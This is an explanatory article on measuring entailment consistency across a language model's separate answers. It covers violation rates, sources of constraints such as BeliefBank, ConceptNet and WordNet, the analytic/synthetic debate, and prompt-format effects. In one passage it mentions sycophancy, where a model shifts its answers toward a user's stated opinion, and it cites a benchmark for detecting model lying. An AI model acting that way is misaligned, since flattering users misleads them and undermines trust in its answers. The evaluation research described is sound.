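# Measuring entailment consistency across a language model's answers

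## What entailment consistency is and why it is measured

Entailment consistency is the degree to which a language model's separate answers are consistent with what they logically imply about each other. Suppose a user asks a model whether Immanuel Kant was a lifelong bachelor, and the model answers yes. In a new conversation, another user asks whether Kant ever had a wife, and the model again answers yes. Neither answer looks wrong on its own, but a lifelong bachelor has never married, so they cannot both be right. We can tell this without checking any facts about Kant's life.

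To find such clashes, a tester picks statements where one implies another, asks the model about each separately, and counts how often the answers violate the implication.

### Basic terms

One statement entails another when the first cannot be true without the second being true. "Maria owns two bicycles" entails "Maria owns a bicycle". Entailment need not hold in reverse, since someone who owns a bicycle may own only one. A paraphrase expresses the same claim in other words, so it and the original entail each other, as with "The shop closes at six" and "Six o'clock is the shop's closing time". A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "vehicle" is to "bicycle". Hypernyms are an easy source of entailments, because every bicycle is also a vehicle.

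The negation of a statement is true exactly when the statement is false. For example, "The shop is not open" is the negation of "The shop is open". Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, violated this simple relation by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from earlier experiments.

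A contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true, such as that a shop stayed shut all day and that it opened at noon. One claim need not be the negation of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", of which exactly one is true, from the claims that a dog is black and that it is white, which may both be false. Claims that something belongs to each of two mutually exclusive categories may also both be false. Nothing is both a bird and a fish, but many things are neither, so a model can consistently answer no to both "Is a frog a bird?" and "Is a frog a fish?"

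Researchers write these relations as constraints. A constraint is a rule that if a model gives one answer (the condition), it should give a certain other answer (the conclusion). Each constraint applies in only one direction, so *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), a system that repairs inconsistent answers, needed two for each pair of mutually exclusive categories. For example, one constraint goes from "bird" to "not a fish", and the other from "fish" to "not a bird".

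### Consistency, accuracy, agreement and inference

Accuracy is the match between answers and facts. It can come apart from consistency completely, as two invented models show.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a mammal? | yes | no | yes |
| Is a whale a fish? | no | yes | yes |
| Does a whale have gills? | no | yes | no |

Suppose two models are asked whether a whale is a mammal, whether it is a fish, and whether it has gills. Their answers are checked against three constraints: a mammal is not a fish, a fish is not a mammal, and a fish has gills. Model A says a whale is a fish with gills and not a mammal, which is wrong on every question but breaks no constraint. Model B says a whale is a mammal and a fish and has no gills, which is right on two questions but breaks all three constraints. The usual measure of inconsistency is the violation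 rate, τ, which is the share of constraints whose conclusion the model does not accept, among those whose condition it accepts. Here τ is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B, even though Model B answers more questions correctly.

Answers that are all correct are also consistent. If one statement entails another and the first is true, the second is true as well, so a model that answers both correctly accepts both. If a model accepts the first and rejects the second, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the conflict alone does not show which. For example, a tester might ask a model about 100 pairs in which the first statement entails the second, with no statement in more than one pair. If the model accepts the first statement and rejects the second in 20 pairs, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong.

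Agreement among repeated samples is different from entailment consistency, but the terms are easy to confuse. A model's answer usually involves a random draw, so a tester can ask one question fifty times and see how often the same answer comes back. Much of the literature calls this "self-consistency", but Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same word for the fit between answers to different questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) more clearly calls the first consistency over samples and the second consistency over inputs.

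A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics, with fifty answers per question in each run. When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers to a multiple-choice question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. One weakness is that the students who collected the answers did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun on a recorded version gave the same average agreement (89%), and only 48% of its majority answers were correct.

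A language model may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, so repeating the question does not reveal the error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers per question and singled out the cases where all fifteen matched and were wrong. A detector that treats disagreement as the sign of error scored 0.46 on these cases, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.88 on errors where the answers varied. Asking about a statement that the answer implies may catch an error that repetition misses, since the model may still reject something that follows from its false answer.

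Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another when both are in the prompt. In the standard form, used in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the prompt contains both "Kant was a lifelong bachelor" and "Kant had a wife", the model only has to compare them. When asked about each sentence in a separate conversation, it has to rely on what it has stored about Kant both times, and its two answers may not match. High scores on inference are therefore weak evidence about consistency. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) lists accuracies of about 90% to 94.7% on SNLI, a large standard set of sentence pairs, but those figures don't measure how the same models would answer about the two sentences separately.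 Cheng and colleagues make a similar distinction between solving a single logic problem and avoiding contradictions across questions. They cite Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

### Implications of meaning and regularities of fact

The inference datasets also mix different kinds of links. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that their labels depend both on what words mean and on knowledge of the world. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that the labels record what typical annotators perceive as a consequence, so a model can score well by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Someone building a consistency test has reason to be stricter about which links to count as entailments.

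A meaning-based implication holds because of what the words mean. Carnap's *Meaning Postulates* (1952) gives the example "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married" and points out that understanding the sentence is enough to establish its truth. An empirical regularity holds because of how the world is, and it may have exceptions. For example, most birds can fly, but some cannot. Being sure of a regularity does not make it true by meaning. Carnap observed that someone can use the word "raven" in a sense that allows for a non-black raven and still be greatly surprised to find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) notes that a competent speaker may well wonder whether all pediatricians are rich, but would find the claim that some are not doctors barely intelligible. W. V. O. Quine rejected the whole distinction, and the borderline is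 hard to draw, but clear cases are enough to show why the distinction matters for testing.

A conflict between a model's answers proves an error when the constraint is an entailment, but not when it is a regularity with exceptions. For example, a model that accepts "A penguin is a bird" and rejects "A penguin can fly" violates the constraint from "bird" to "can fly", even though both answers are correct.

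Real errors may also differ in their causes. A model that accepts that a sparrow is a bird but denies that it can fly may simply lack a fact about sparrows. Denying that a bachelor is unmarried is odder, because anyone who understands the word already has the information needed to answer the second question. Something may be missing from what the model has stored for "bachelor", but the Kant case shows that there are other possible explanations. A model with unsteady information about Kant's life could guess yes both times while handling the word "bachelor" perfectly well, and a bias towards answering yes would produce the same pair of answers.

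### How a model produces an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model generates text. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again.

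A model's "yes" is a choice from a probability distribution over tokens. Suppose that after a question about Kant the model assigns 0.7 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to other tokens. Software that always takes the most likely token will return "yes" every time, while software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will return it about seven times in ten. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the probability of "yes" also depends on that reasoning. A test therefore has to specify whether it records the probabilities, the most likely answer or a sampled answer, and whether the model reasons first.

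Herrmann and Levinstein also note that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Asking questions in separate conversations is informative because the first answer cannot influence the second, so any consistency between them has to come from the model itself and from what the two prompts have in common.

Once answers are probabilistic, implications can be treated in the same way. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) defines the probability that a statement f entails a statement g as

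P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − (total probability of the situations in which f is true and g is false).

If a model's answers give a probability of 0.06 to Kant having been a lifelong bachelor with a wife, the entailment from "bachelor" to "no wife" scores 0.94. This score can be high just because the model seldom accepts the condition f, here "bachelor". If the model gives "bachelor" a probability of only 0.1, it violates the entailment in 60% of the cases where the condition holds. The violation rate avoids this problem by leaving out constraints whose condition the model does not accept.

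### Reasons for measuring it

The practical reason to measure consistency is reliability, since a conflict between answers exposes an error without an answer key. This is useful where nobody has checked the facts. Pres and colleagues argue more generally that many faults are difficult or impossible to detect by looking at one answer at a time. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards the user's stated opinion. Every reply can look sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions.

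Consistency can also raise confidence in an answer already known to be right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a correct answer rests on connected knowledge or is isolated, using separate prompts about neighbouring facts. The argument is Bayesian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with connected knowledge gets each neighbouring question right with probability 0.9, that a model without it does so with probability 0.5, and that the answers are independent in both cases. Five correct answers then multiply the odds that the model has connected knowledge by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which separate prompts satisfy only approximately. The method also needs the correct answers to the neighbouring questions, so it loses the main convenience of a pure consistency test.

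Entailment consistency is also measured because it helps show what a model believes. In this literature, a belief is a statement the model affirms with some strength; whether that is real belief is a separate question. Kassner and colleagues expect a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer however the question is phrased, and to answer correctly about what follows, such as that eagles lay eggs. If it doesn't, an observer cannot say what the model believes about eagles. This matters for research on honesty because a lie is a statement that departs from what the speaker believes, so a model with no settled belief about something cannot lie about it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, therefore checks that a model's belief holds up across related questions. Larger models passed those checks more often.

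For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is only one of four requirements on a belief-like state inside a model, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use. They recommend looking for such states in the model's internal activity because they think its behaviour provides so little evidence. Behaviour has since turned out to be more informative than that suggests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, including patients who might have kidney disease. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that the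 best current models hold steady positions when the framing changes. But all 16 prompts about a case concern the same unknown fact, so the experiment does not test whether a model that accepts one statement also accepts a different statement that follows from it.

Researchers also measure consistency to learn what a model's concepts are like. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model first produced an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), or a deliberate non-example. In a separate query, it then judged whether its own output was an instance of the concept. A model with an unusual but stable idea of a slant rhyme would pass. All the models examined showed some incoherence, with scores from 0.02 to 0.64, where higher is worse, so at least part of the problem was that they applied concepts inconsistently, rather than using a wrong but stable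 definition. These scores don't cover the much stronger models that have appeared since.

### History

Kassner and colleagues trace the goal of entailment consistency to John McCarthy, who in 1959 imagined a program that would hold its beliefs as formal propositions and work out what follows from them. Research on implication in ordinary language instead developed through textual entailment challenges in the 2000s and then the large datasets SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), all of which present the two sentences together. GLUE combined several such tasks in one benchmark in 2018. At about that time, a few groups began comparing a model's answers across questions, and in 2019 Li and colleagues introduced the violation measure that *BeliefBank* adopted in 2021. By 2025, when Cheng and colleagues surveyed this work, it had become a distinct field with separate methods for implication, negation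 and transitivity. Pres and colleagues argued in 2026 that developers should train models for consistency directly, because ordinary training scores each input separately.

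## Choosing and checking the implications

Exceptions like the penguin can inflate the violation rate. If a test applies the rule from "bird" to "can fly" to 50 birds, four of them flightless, a model that answers every question correctly still has a violation rate of 8%. Ambiguous words also inflate the rate, because the model may answer using a different sense of the word from the one the tester intended. Ready-made sources of implications contain many exceptions and ambiguous words.

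### Where constraints come from

Dictionaries are the obvious place to start looking for implications. Boas (2025) gives "A man who is not married" as a simplified dictionary paraphrase of "bachelor", which a tester can split into the rules that "bachelor" implies "man" and that "bachelor" implies "not married". But lexicographers leave out background they expect readers to know. The linguist Charles Fillmore, in *Lexicography and Ethnographic Semantics* (1994), discusses an entry for the fluid dynamics term "Kármán vortex street". A newcomer could not tell from the entry what it means for a body to shed a vortex, and looking up "body", "shed" and "vortex" separately would help little. The missing background matters most when a tester reverses a definition and infers "bachelor" from "man who is not married".

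WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from broader to narrower categories, is an easy source of hypernym rules, such as "a poodle is a dog". It is less useful for mutual exclusivity, because two categories under the same heading may overlap. If a hierarchy lists both "poodle" and "puppy" directly under "dog", a tester who assumes that such categories are mutually exclusive will get the false rule that no poodle is a puppy.

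ConceptNet is a large graph of everyday knowledge, stored as triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). It covers parts, properties and abilities as well as categories, but a triple does not specify whether the link holds always, usually or only sometimes. Some entries are not general statements. For example, a collection of ConceptNet sentences on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face includes "My watch is slow" as an example of a property. An automatic conversion would turn this into a rule that watches are slow.

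Templates turn triples into sentences and can add negations automatically. For example, Hugging Face's *lama primed negated* dataset pairs "Birds can fly" with "Birds cannot fly". If these mean "All birds can fly" and "No birds can fly", both are false, and a model is right to reject both. Sentences about one individual avoid this problem, since exactly one of "This robin can fly" and "This robin cannot fly" is true.

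A language model can also supply the rules. Kassner and colleagues suggest asking the tested model questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" and "Do dogs have tails?" They expect this to save a lot of manual work but add noise. It would also address a concern raised in *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, that a model may never have learned the rules testers hold it to. If a model answers yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does every bird have feathers?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feathers?", at least one of the three answers is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to establish that the rule is true. The questions must be worded strictly, though, because answering yes to "Do dogs have tails?" doesn't mean agreeing that every dog has one.

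### The BeliefBank constraint set

The constraint set for the repair system *BeliefBank* is an example of how these sources are used in practice. Kassner and colleagues began with 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", that occur more than 100 times in ConceptNet, leaving out plurals, obscure concepts and highly ambiguous words such as "bat". They then collected the ConceptNet triples about these concepts with any of six relations: IsA, HasA, MadeOf, PartOf, HasProperty and CapableOf. They used simple templates to turn each triple into a rule, so that (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Finally, they checked the rules by hand and removed those that were factually wrong.

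The mutual exclusivity rules come from pairs of neighbouring categories in the ConceptNet and WordNet hierarchies. The paper assumes that nothing belongs to both categories in a pair, which it calls an approximation. The 388 pairs give 776 rules, one in each direction. With the 1,836 forward implications, that makes 2,612 constraints.

The violation rate depends on the mix of forward implications and exclusivity rules. A model that answered yes to every question would satisfy all the forward implications and break all the exclusivity rules, for a violation rate of 776/2,612, or about 30%. If the test included only forward implications, the same model's rate would be zero.

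The set also has weaker backward rules, which the total of 2,612 leaves out. One of them runs from "X has a tail" to "X is a dog, or a cat, or ...", listing every entity in the set that has a tail. These rules were meant to make the repair program less likely to mark everything false, since if it marks "X has a tail" true, it has to mark at least one animal on the list true as well. But such a rule is less reliable the more animals its list leaves out. In one case the program changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat", because several weak rules supported the change, given that rats have tails and catch mice.

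Kassner and colleagues also needed correct answers to compare the model with. They chose 85 animals and plants, such as the poodle, and substituted each one for X in the rules. They labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the rules to work out the rest. For example, if "a poodle is a dog" is true, then "a poodle has a tail" is true and "a poodle is a bird" is false. This produced 12,525 labelled facts, or about 147 for each animal or plant.

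They call these labels "silver" because the rules may have exceptions. But labels derived from the rules cannot reveal mistakes in the rules. Suppose a tester added the Manx, a breed of cat often born without a tail. A rule from "cat" to "has a tail" would label "a Manx has a tail" as true, and a model that sensibly answered no would score lower on both accuracy and consistency.

The set does not record which rules are definitional. Some examples from the paper can be sorted as follows.

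| Rule | Kind | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| dog → animal | definitional | none in ordinary use |
| dog → not a bird | definitional, on the usual reading | none in ordinary use |
| bird → has wings | nearly always true | the extinct moa |
| dog → has a tail | usually true | dogs born without one |
| has a tail → dog, cat or another listed animal | true only if the list is complete | any tailed thing not listed, such as a comet |

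The ConceptNet relation is a rough guide to whether a rule is definitional or a regularity. IsA rules are mostly definitional, while HasA and CapableOf rules are mostly regularities, but "A dog is a pet" is an IsA rule and is only usually true. Filtering by hand for factual correctness does not separate the two kinds, since most people would accept "dogs have tails". The weights, which set the penalty for breaking each rule, do not separate them either. Kassner and colleagues tuned one weight for all the forward and exclusivity rules and another for the backward rules, so breaking "a dog is an animal" carries the same penalty as breaking "a dog has a tail". This is reasonable for a system meant to improve answers about typical animals and plants, but the set is poorly suited to studying word meaning unless someone sorts the rules first.

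### Carnap and Quine on meaning and fact

Carnap's approach to separating the definitional rules was to list them. A meaning postulate is a sentence that the builder of a formal language lays down to fix how its words relate. The postulate for "bachelor" is

∀x (Bachelor(x) → ¬Married(x)),

or "for every x, if x is a bachelor, x is not married". A statement is then analytic, or true by meaning, if it follows logically from the postulates.

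The method also works for relations. Carnap postulates that "warmer than" is transitive (if a is warmer than b and b is warmer than c, then a is warmer than c) and that nothing is warmer than itself. It follows that two things cannot each be warmer than the other, because transitivity would then make the first warmer than itself. A tester who accepts both postulates can therefore add this constraint without justifying it separately.

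Carnap says that choosing which postulates to include is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision". If the builder wants "raven" to rule out anything that isn't black, they can add that postulate without surveying English speakers. This works for an invented language, and Carnap limited his proposal to those. Someone testing a language model can't simply decide what words mean, because the model learned them from the way other people use them. *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955) treats the analysis of meaning in existing languages as an empirical investigation.

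Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, had already argued that nobody had explained what it is for a sentence to be true by meaning. He starts from "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" can become false if we reinterpret "bachelor", but it turns into the first sentence if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So the explanation depends on synonymy, and Quine asks what makes two expressions synonymous. Dictionaries can't settle this, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting how people already use the word.

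Synonyms might be defined as expressions that we can swap anywhere without making a true sentence false. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail this test in "bachelor of arts", but Quine avoids the problem by treating that phrase as a single word. A more serious problem is that expressions with different meanings can pass. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, we can swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" throughout a simple language. Adding "necessarily" to the language would distinguish them, since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But we can only use "necessarily" in this way if we already understand which statements are true by meaning, which is what we were trying to explain.

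Quine thinks lists of rules have the same weakness. We can learn from a list which sentences someone has labelled as rules of meaning, but not what the label means. He concludes that the difference is one of degree. We can hold on to any statement if we change enough others, and no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. Some are easier to give up than others. We would quickly drop the claim that there are brick houses on Elm Street if we went there and saw none, but much more slowly abandon a principle of physics.

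Carnap did not share this scepticism, and neither did Paul Grice, P. F. Strawson and Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they found it implausible that so intuitive a distinction has no basis. People agree about an indefinite number of new examples as well as the familiar ones, such as that sauntering is a kind of movement. This agreement doesn't give Quine the definition he asked for, but a tester can measure it on cases that nobody has memorised from a philosophy book.

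### Grading implications without a sharp line

A tester can find errors using any rule without exceptions, whether it holds because of what words mean or because of facts about the world. Quine says that for most purposes it is enough for two expressions to apply to the same things. The reason a rule holds matters only when the tester wants to explain an error.

For that purpose, Quine's picture suggests grading implications by how readily speakers would give them up. This works only roughly, because how firmly people hold a statement depends on their confidence in it as well as on what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anyone would give up "There have been black dogs", which is plainly a matter of fact, while "Bachelors are unmarried" has so little bearing on our other beliefs that we could easily revise it if we wanted to.

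A better test is whether speakers can make sense of an exception. We can imagine that nobody has eyes, however sure we are that some people do, but a married bachelor seems unintelligible. We can then ask what would change if speakers accepted the exception. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms and later found better tests, without changing what "polio" meant. But someone who proposed calling unmarried women bachelors would be changing the meaning of "bachelor".

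These questions sort implications into four levels, from strongest to weakest. The strongest implications, such as from "bachelor" to "unmarried", have no exceptions that speakers can make sense of. Implications at the second level, perhaps including the one from "has a heart" to "has kidneys", have imaginable exceptions but no known ones. The third level contains rules with rare exceptions, such as from "dog" to "has a tail", and the fourth contains loose associations, such as from "bachelor" to "lives alone".

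Some words make grading easier. Putnam described "one-criterion" words, such as "bachelor", "widow" and "ophthalmologist", where there seems to be just one way to tell whether the word applies. Jerry Fodor objected that there are always other ways, such as asking a man's friends whether he is a bachelor. His objection counts against using the idea to define truth by meaning, but one-criterion words are still good for testing. Theoretical terms such as "mass" and "electron" are worse for testing because no small set of their uses seems to be basic to the rest.

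Some items depend on how a word is used, so the tester has to decide which reading to adopt. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) gives the example "No mammals live in water", which could be true by definition for someone who chose to use "mammal" to exclude whales. People who build shared technical vocabularies face the same choice every time they revise a term. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (Fabry, Barton and Ethier, 2025) argues that these people need to separate the features that make a term what it is from those they can change in a new version. A tester can likewise record the intended reading of each word next to the item.

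Asking speakers won't settle every case, because someone who rejects an exception may be expressing a stubborn belief about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an Ontario court case from about 2001 over laws that limited marriage to heterosexual couples. Two philosophers gave opposing testimony on whether the meaning of "marriage" was tied to heterosexuality. A tester should leave out implications that divide informed speakers like this, or at least report them separately.

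### The word "bachelor"

The standard example of a meaning-based implication needs a good deal of care because it relies on "bachelor", a word with many senses. In *Frames for the Semantics of Bachelor*, Persson goes through the senses in the Oxford English Dictionary. The word first referred to a young knight who followed another's banner. Later it also meant a junior member of a guild, the holder of a first university degree, an unmarried man of marriageable age, a young male fur seal kept away from the breeding grounds by adult bulls, and a size of roofing slate. Persson thinks most of these senses grew out of the single idea of being below the top level.

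The implication from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is safe once we fix the marital sense. Otherwise it fails, since many people with bachelor's degrees are married, as are many Knights Bachelor, and marriage doesn't apply to bachelor seals. The word also has figurative uses, as when someone says that a man married for years is still really a bachelor, presumably because of how he behaves.

The implication to "man" is nearly as safe, but "bachelor" has also been applied to women. Persson cites a now-obsolete use in a 1632 line by Ben Jonson, and "bachelor girl" has been in use since the 1890s.

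The converse, from "unmarried" to "bachelor", fails because women and children can be unmarried. Narrowing the condition to "unmarried adult man" helps, but some cases are still disputed. The Pope is an unmarried adult man, and many people would hesitate to call him a bachelor. *Frame semantics*, an overview of Fillmore's approach, explains that a word represents a category of experience, and that describing its meaning includes finding out why a community created the category. The category "bachelor" probably has to do with an expectation that men marry at a certain age, which does not apply to Catholic priests. George Lakoff gives a related explanation, that people form categories using "idealized cognitive models", or simplified pictures of how the world works. Vervaeke criticises Lakoff's theory, but a tester can see that speakers disagree about the Pope without choosing between theories.

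This disagreement doesn't affect the forward implication, because the Pope is unmarried whether or not he is a bachelor. *Note on analyticity and the definability of "bachelor"* observes that anyone who holds that bachelors are unmarried by definition seems to need a definition of the word, and that critics such as Fodor deny that there are any true definitions. The one-way rule requires only that nobody counts as a bachelor while married, whereas a full definition would also have to settle the Pope's case.

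People also associate many things with bachelors that don't follow from the word. Evans and Green (2006) describe a traditional view in which "unmarried adult male" is the core meaning, and connotations such as bachelor pads and dirty laundry are general knowledge. These associations also vary. Persson searched a 56-million-word collection of English for adjectives used before "bachelor" and found 22 positive uses, such as "eligible" and "carefree", 13 negative ones, such as "lonely" and "reclusive", and 52 others, mostly neutral.

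| Condition | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is a bachelor (marital sense) | Tom is unmarried | safe |
| Tom is a bachelor (marital sense) | Tom is a man | safe in current usage |
| Tom is unmarried | Tom is a bachelor | fails if Tom is a child |
| Tom is an unmarried adult man | Tom is a bachelor | disputed if Tom is a priest |
| Tom is a bachelor of arts | Tom is unmarried | fails |
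| Tom is a bachelor (marital sense) | Tom lives alone | loose association |

### A checking procedure

The following checks catch most of these problems before a model sees any questions.

1. Fix the sense of every important word. Kassner and colleagues excluded "bat" but used "swallow", which is also a verb, and the earlier version of their paper concedes that smaller ambiguities may explain some of the model's errors. People can be misled too. Fischer and Herbelot (2022), in *Experimental argument analysis*, describe a bias in how people understand words with several related senses, so human judges also need to know which sense is meant. A little context often helps, as long as it doesn't give away the conclusion.

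2. Check the direction. Read each rule backwards and ask whether it still holds. If it doesn't, make sure that no template has added the converse. If a backward rule relies on a list of alternatives, include it only if the list is complete for everything in the test.

3. Look for exceptions among the actual people, animals or objects in the test. The rule from "dog" to "has a tail" does no harm if every dog in the test has a tail. If some exceptions have to stay, calculate how often a fully correct model would break the rules, as in the example of the 50 birds, and report this figure next to the violation rate.

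4. Measure human agreement. Ask speakers individually whether they can make sense of an exception, and whether accepting it would change the meaning of the word. A small panel gives only a rough answer. If 20 randomly chosen speakers all agree, the true share of dissenters could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is worth including people from different backgrounds, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2001 experiment in which Asian and Western students differed over whether a person in a standard philosophical example had knowledge.

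5. Build matched pairs of definitional and empirical items. "If Ann's neighbour is a grandfather, he is a parent" holds because of what "grandfather" means, while "If Ann's neighbour is a grandfather, he is over twenty" holds because of human biology. The two share a condition, have almost no exceptions, and call for the same answer, so a yes-bias affects both. The conclusions should also be similar in length, in how common their words are, and in whether they contain a negation. "Unmarried", for instance, has one built in, and a model might stumble over the "un-" rather than over what it has stored about bachelors.

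## Asking the questions and recording the answers

The same model can look fairly consistent or very inconsistent depending on how a tester asks the questions. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Llama 2 7B whether statements about the *BeliefBank* animals and plants were true, using four prompts that differed only in the two words the model could answer with.

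| Answer words | Violation rate (τ) | Negation consistency | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| yes / no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| right / wrong | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

F1 measures accuracy and is high only when a model accepts most of the true statements and few false ones. The "right" and "wrong" format produced the lowest violation rate of the four, but also an F1 of 0.03, so the model accepted hardly any of the true statements. The violation rate was low only because it excludes constraints whose condition the model doesn't accept. A tester who had tried only this format would have reported better consistency than with any of the others.

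### Separate conversations or one

In a single conversation, the model receives the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers, with each new question. If it has already said that Kant was a lifelong bachelor, the question about a wife becomes much like natural language inference, and the model could answer it correctly even about an invented person.

The shared transcript can also spread errors. A model that wrongly says a whale is a fish may then say that it has gills, to match its first answer. The violation rate falls, but the model has now given two wrong answers, and asking the questions in the opposite order might have produced two right ones. *BeliefBank* uses the same effect on purpose. According to Cheng and colleagues, it has a solver and a feedback mechanism that feeds earlier beliefs into later questions. A shared transcript can therefore change a model's consistency,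 which is a reason not to use one to measure it.

By default, each question in an entailment test should get its own conversation. A list of questions in one prompt counts as one conversation, and so do separate sessions in a chat product that remembers earlier ones. Testing within one conversation is useful for checking whether a chatbot will contradict itself while talking to a user, but those results should be labeled separately.

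### Answer formats

Yes/no and true/false questions are easy to ask and score. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to reply with one word, and 99.4% of the replies to yes/no questions contained nothing else. When the prompt offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", 92.4% of replies contained only the one word.

Weaker models follow such instructions less reliably. Calanzone and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 2,635 true statements from EntailmentBank, a collection of linked science statements. With yes/no labels, 1,441 replies were neither "yes" nor "no", and all but 6 of the rest were "yes". With true/false labels, only 278 replies were invalid, but 74% of the valid ones were "false". The choice of labels changed how often the model gave a usable answer and which answer it gave more often.

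Multiple choice avoids suggesting an answer, since the prompt names every option, but the order of the options may affect the answer, so half the prompts should list them in reverse. Free text is closest to ordinary use and leaves room to explain that a question is ambiguous. It takes more work, because someone has to turn each reply into a verdict.

A tester also has to decide whether to allow "cannot be determined" as an answer. If it isn't allowed, a model with no steady information has to guess, and its guesses may conflict, as in the Kant case. But allowing it lets a model lower its violation count by accepting very little. A model that always replied "cannot be determined" would never accept a condition, so its violation rate would be undefined. Testers who allow this answer should therefore report commitment, which is how far the model accepts either a statement or its negation instead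 of withholding judgement on both. Forcing a choice is reasonable for facts that any capable model should know, such as that a sparrow is a bird.

### Yes-bias

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question says. In the standard example, from an experiment by Calanzone and colleagues, Llama 2 70B accepted both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. The prompts presented each statement as a "fact" and asked whether it was true. This avoids the ambiguity of asking "Is an albatross not an organism?", since a person who answers yes may mean that it is one. The model gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation in only 20% of pairs with true/false labels and 5% with yes/no labels.

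A model that answers yes to both a true statement and its negation may be biased toward yes, or it may have overlooked the word "not". Adding a false statement separates the two explanations, because a model biased toward yes would still tend to answer yes, while one that only overlooks "not" would answer no.

| Statement | Correct | Yes-bias | Overlooks "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An albatross is an organism | yes | yes | yes |
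| An albatross is not an organism | no | yes | yes |
| An albatross is a virus | no | yes | no |
| An albatross is not a virus | yes | yes | no |

Llama 2 70B also affirmed that an albatross is a virus, which fits a bias toward answering yes, but a tester would want counts for a whole set of statements before drawing a conclusion. Models also sometimes overlook "not". *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) traced many of GPT-3.5's worst negation errors on forecasting questions to misreading the negated question or giving the probability of the original event instead of its opposite. GPT-4 did not have this problem on the same questions.

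The table is a small example of a balanced set, in which half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built a large one. Their prompts give a premise, such as that someone will probably be at a party, and ask whether something follows. It follows that the person might be there, but not that they certainly will. Each question also has a reversed version, with "Is it false that" in place of "Is it true that", which switches the correct answer. The authors then compute

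bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct.

A model that always says yes has a bias of 1, one that always says no has a bias of −1, and one that guesses at random has a bias of about 0. Overall accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, got 54.8% of all questions right, but it scored about 94% where "yes" was correct and under 10% where "no" was, for a bias of 0.84. The floor is the lower of these two accuracies, and only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

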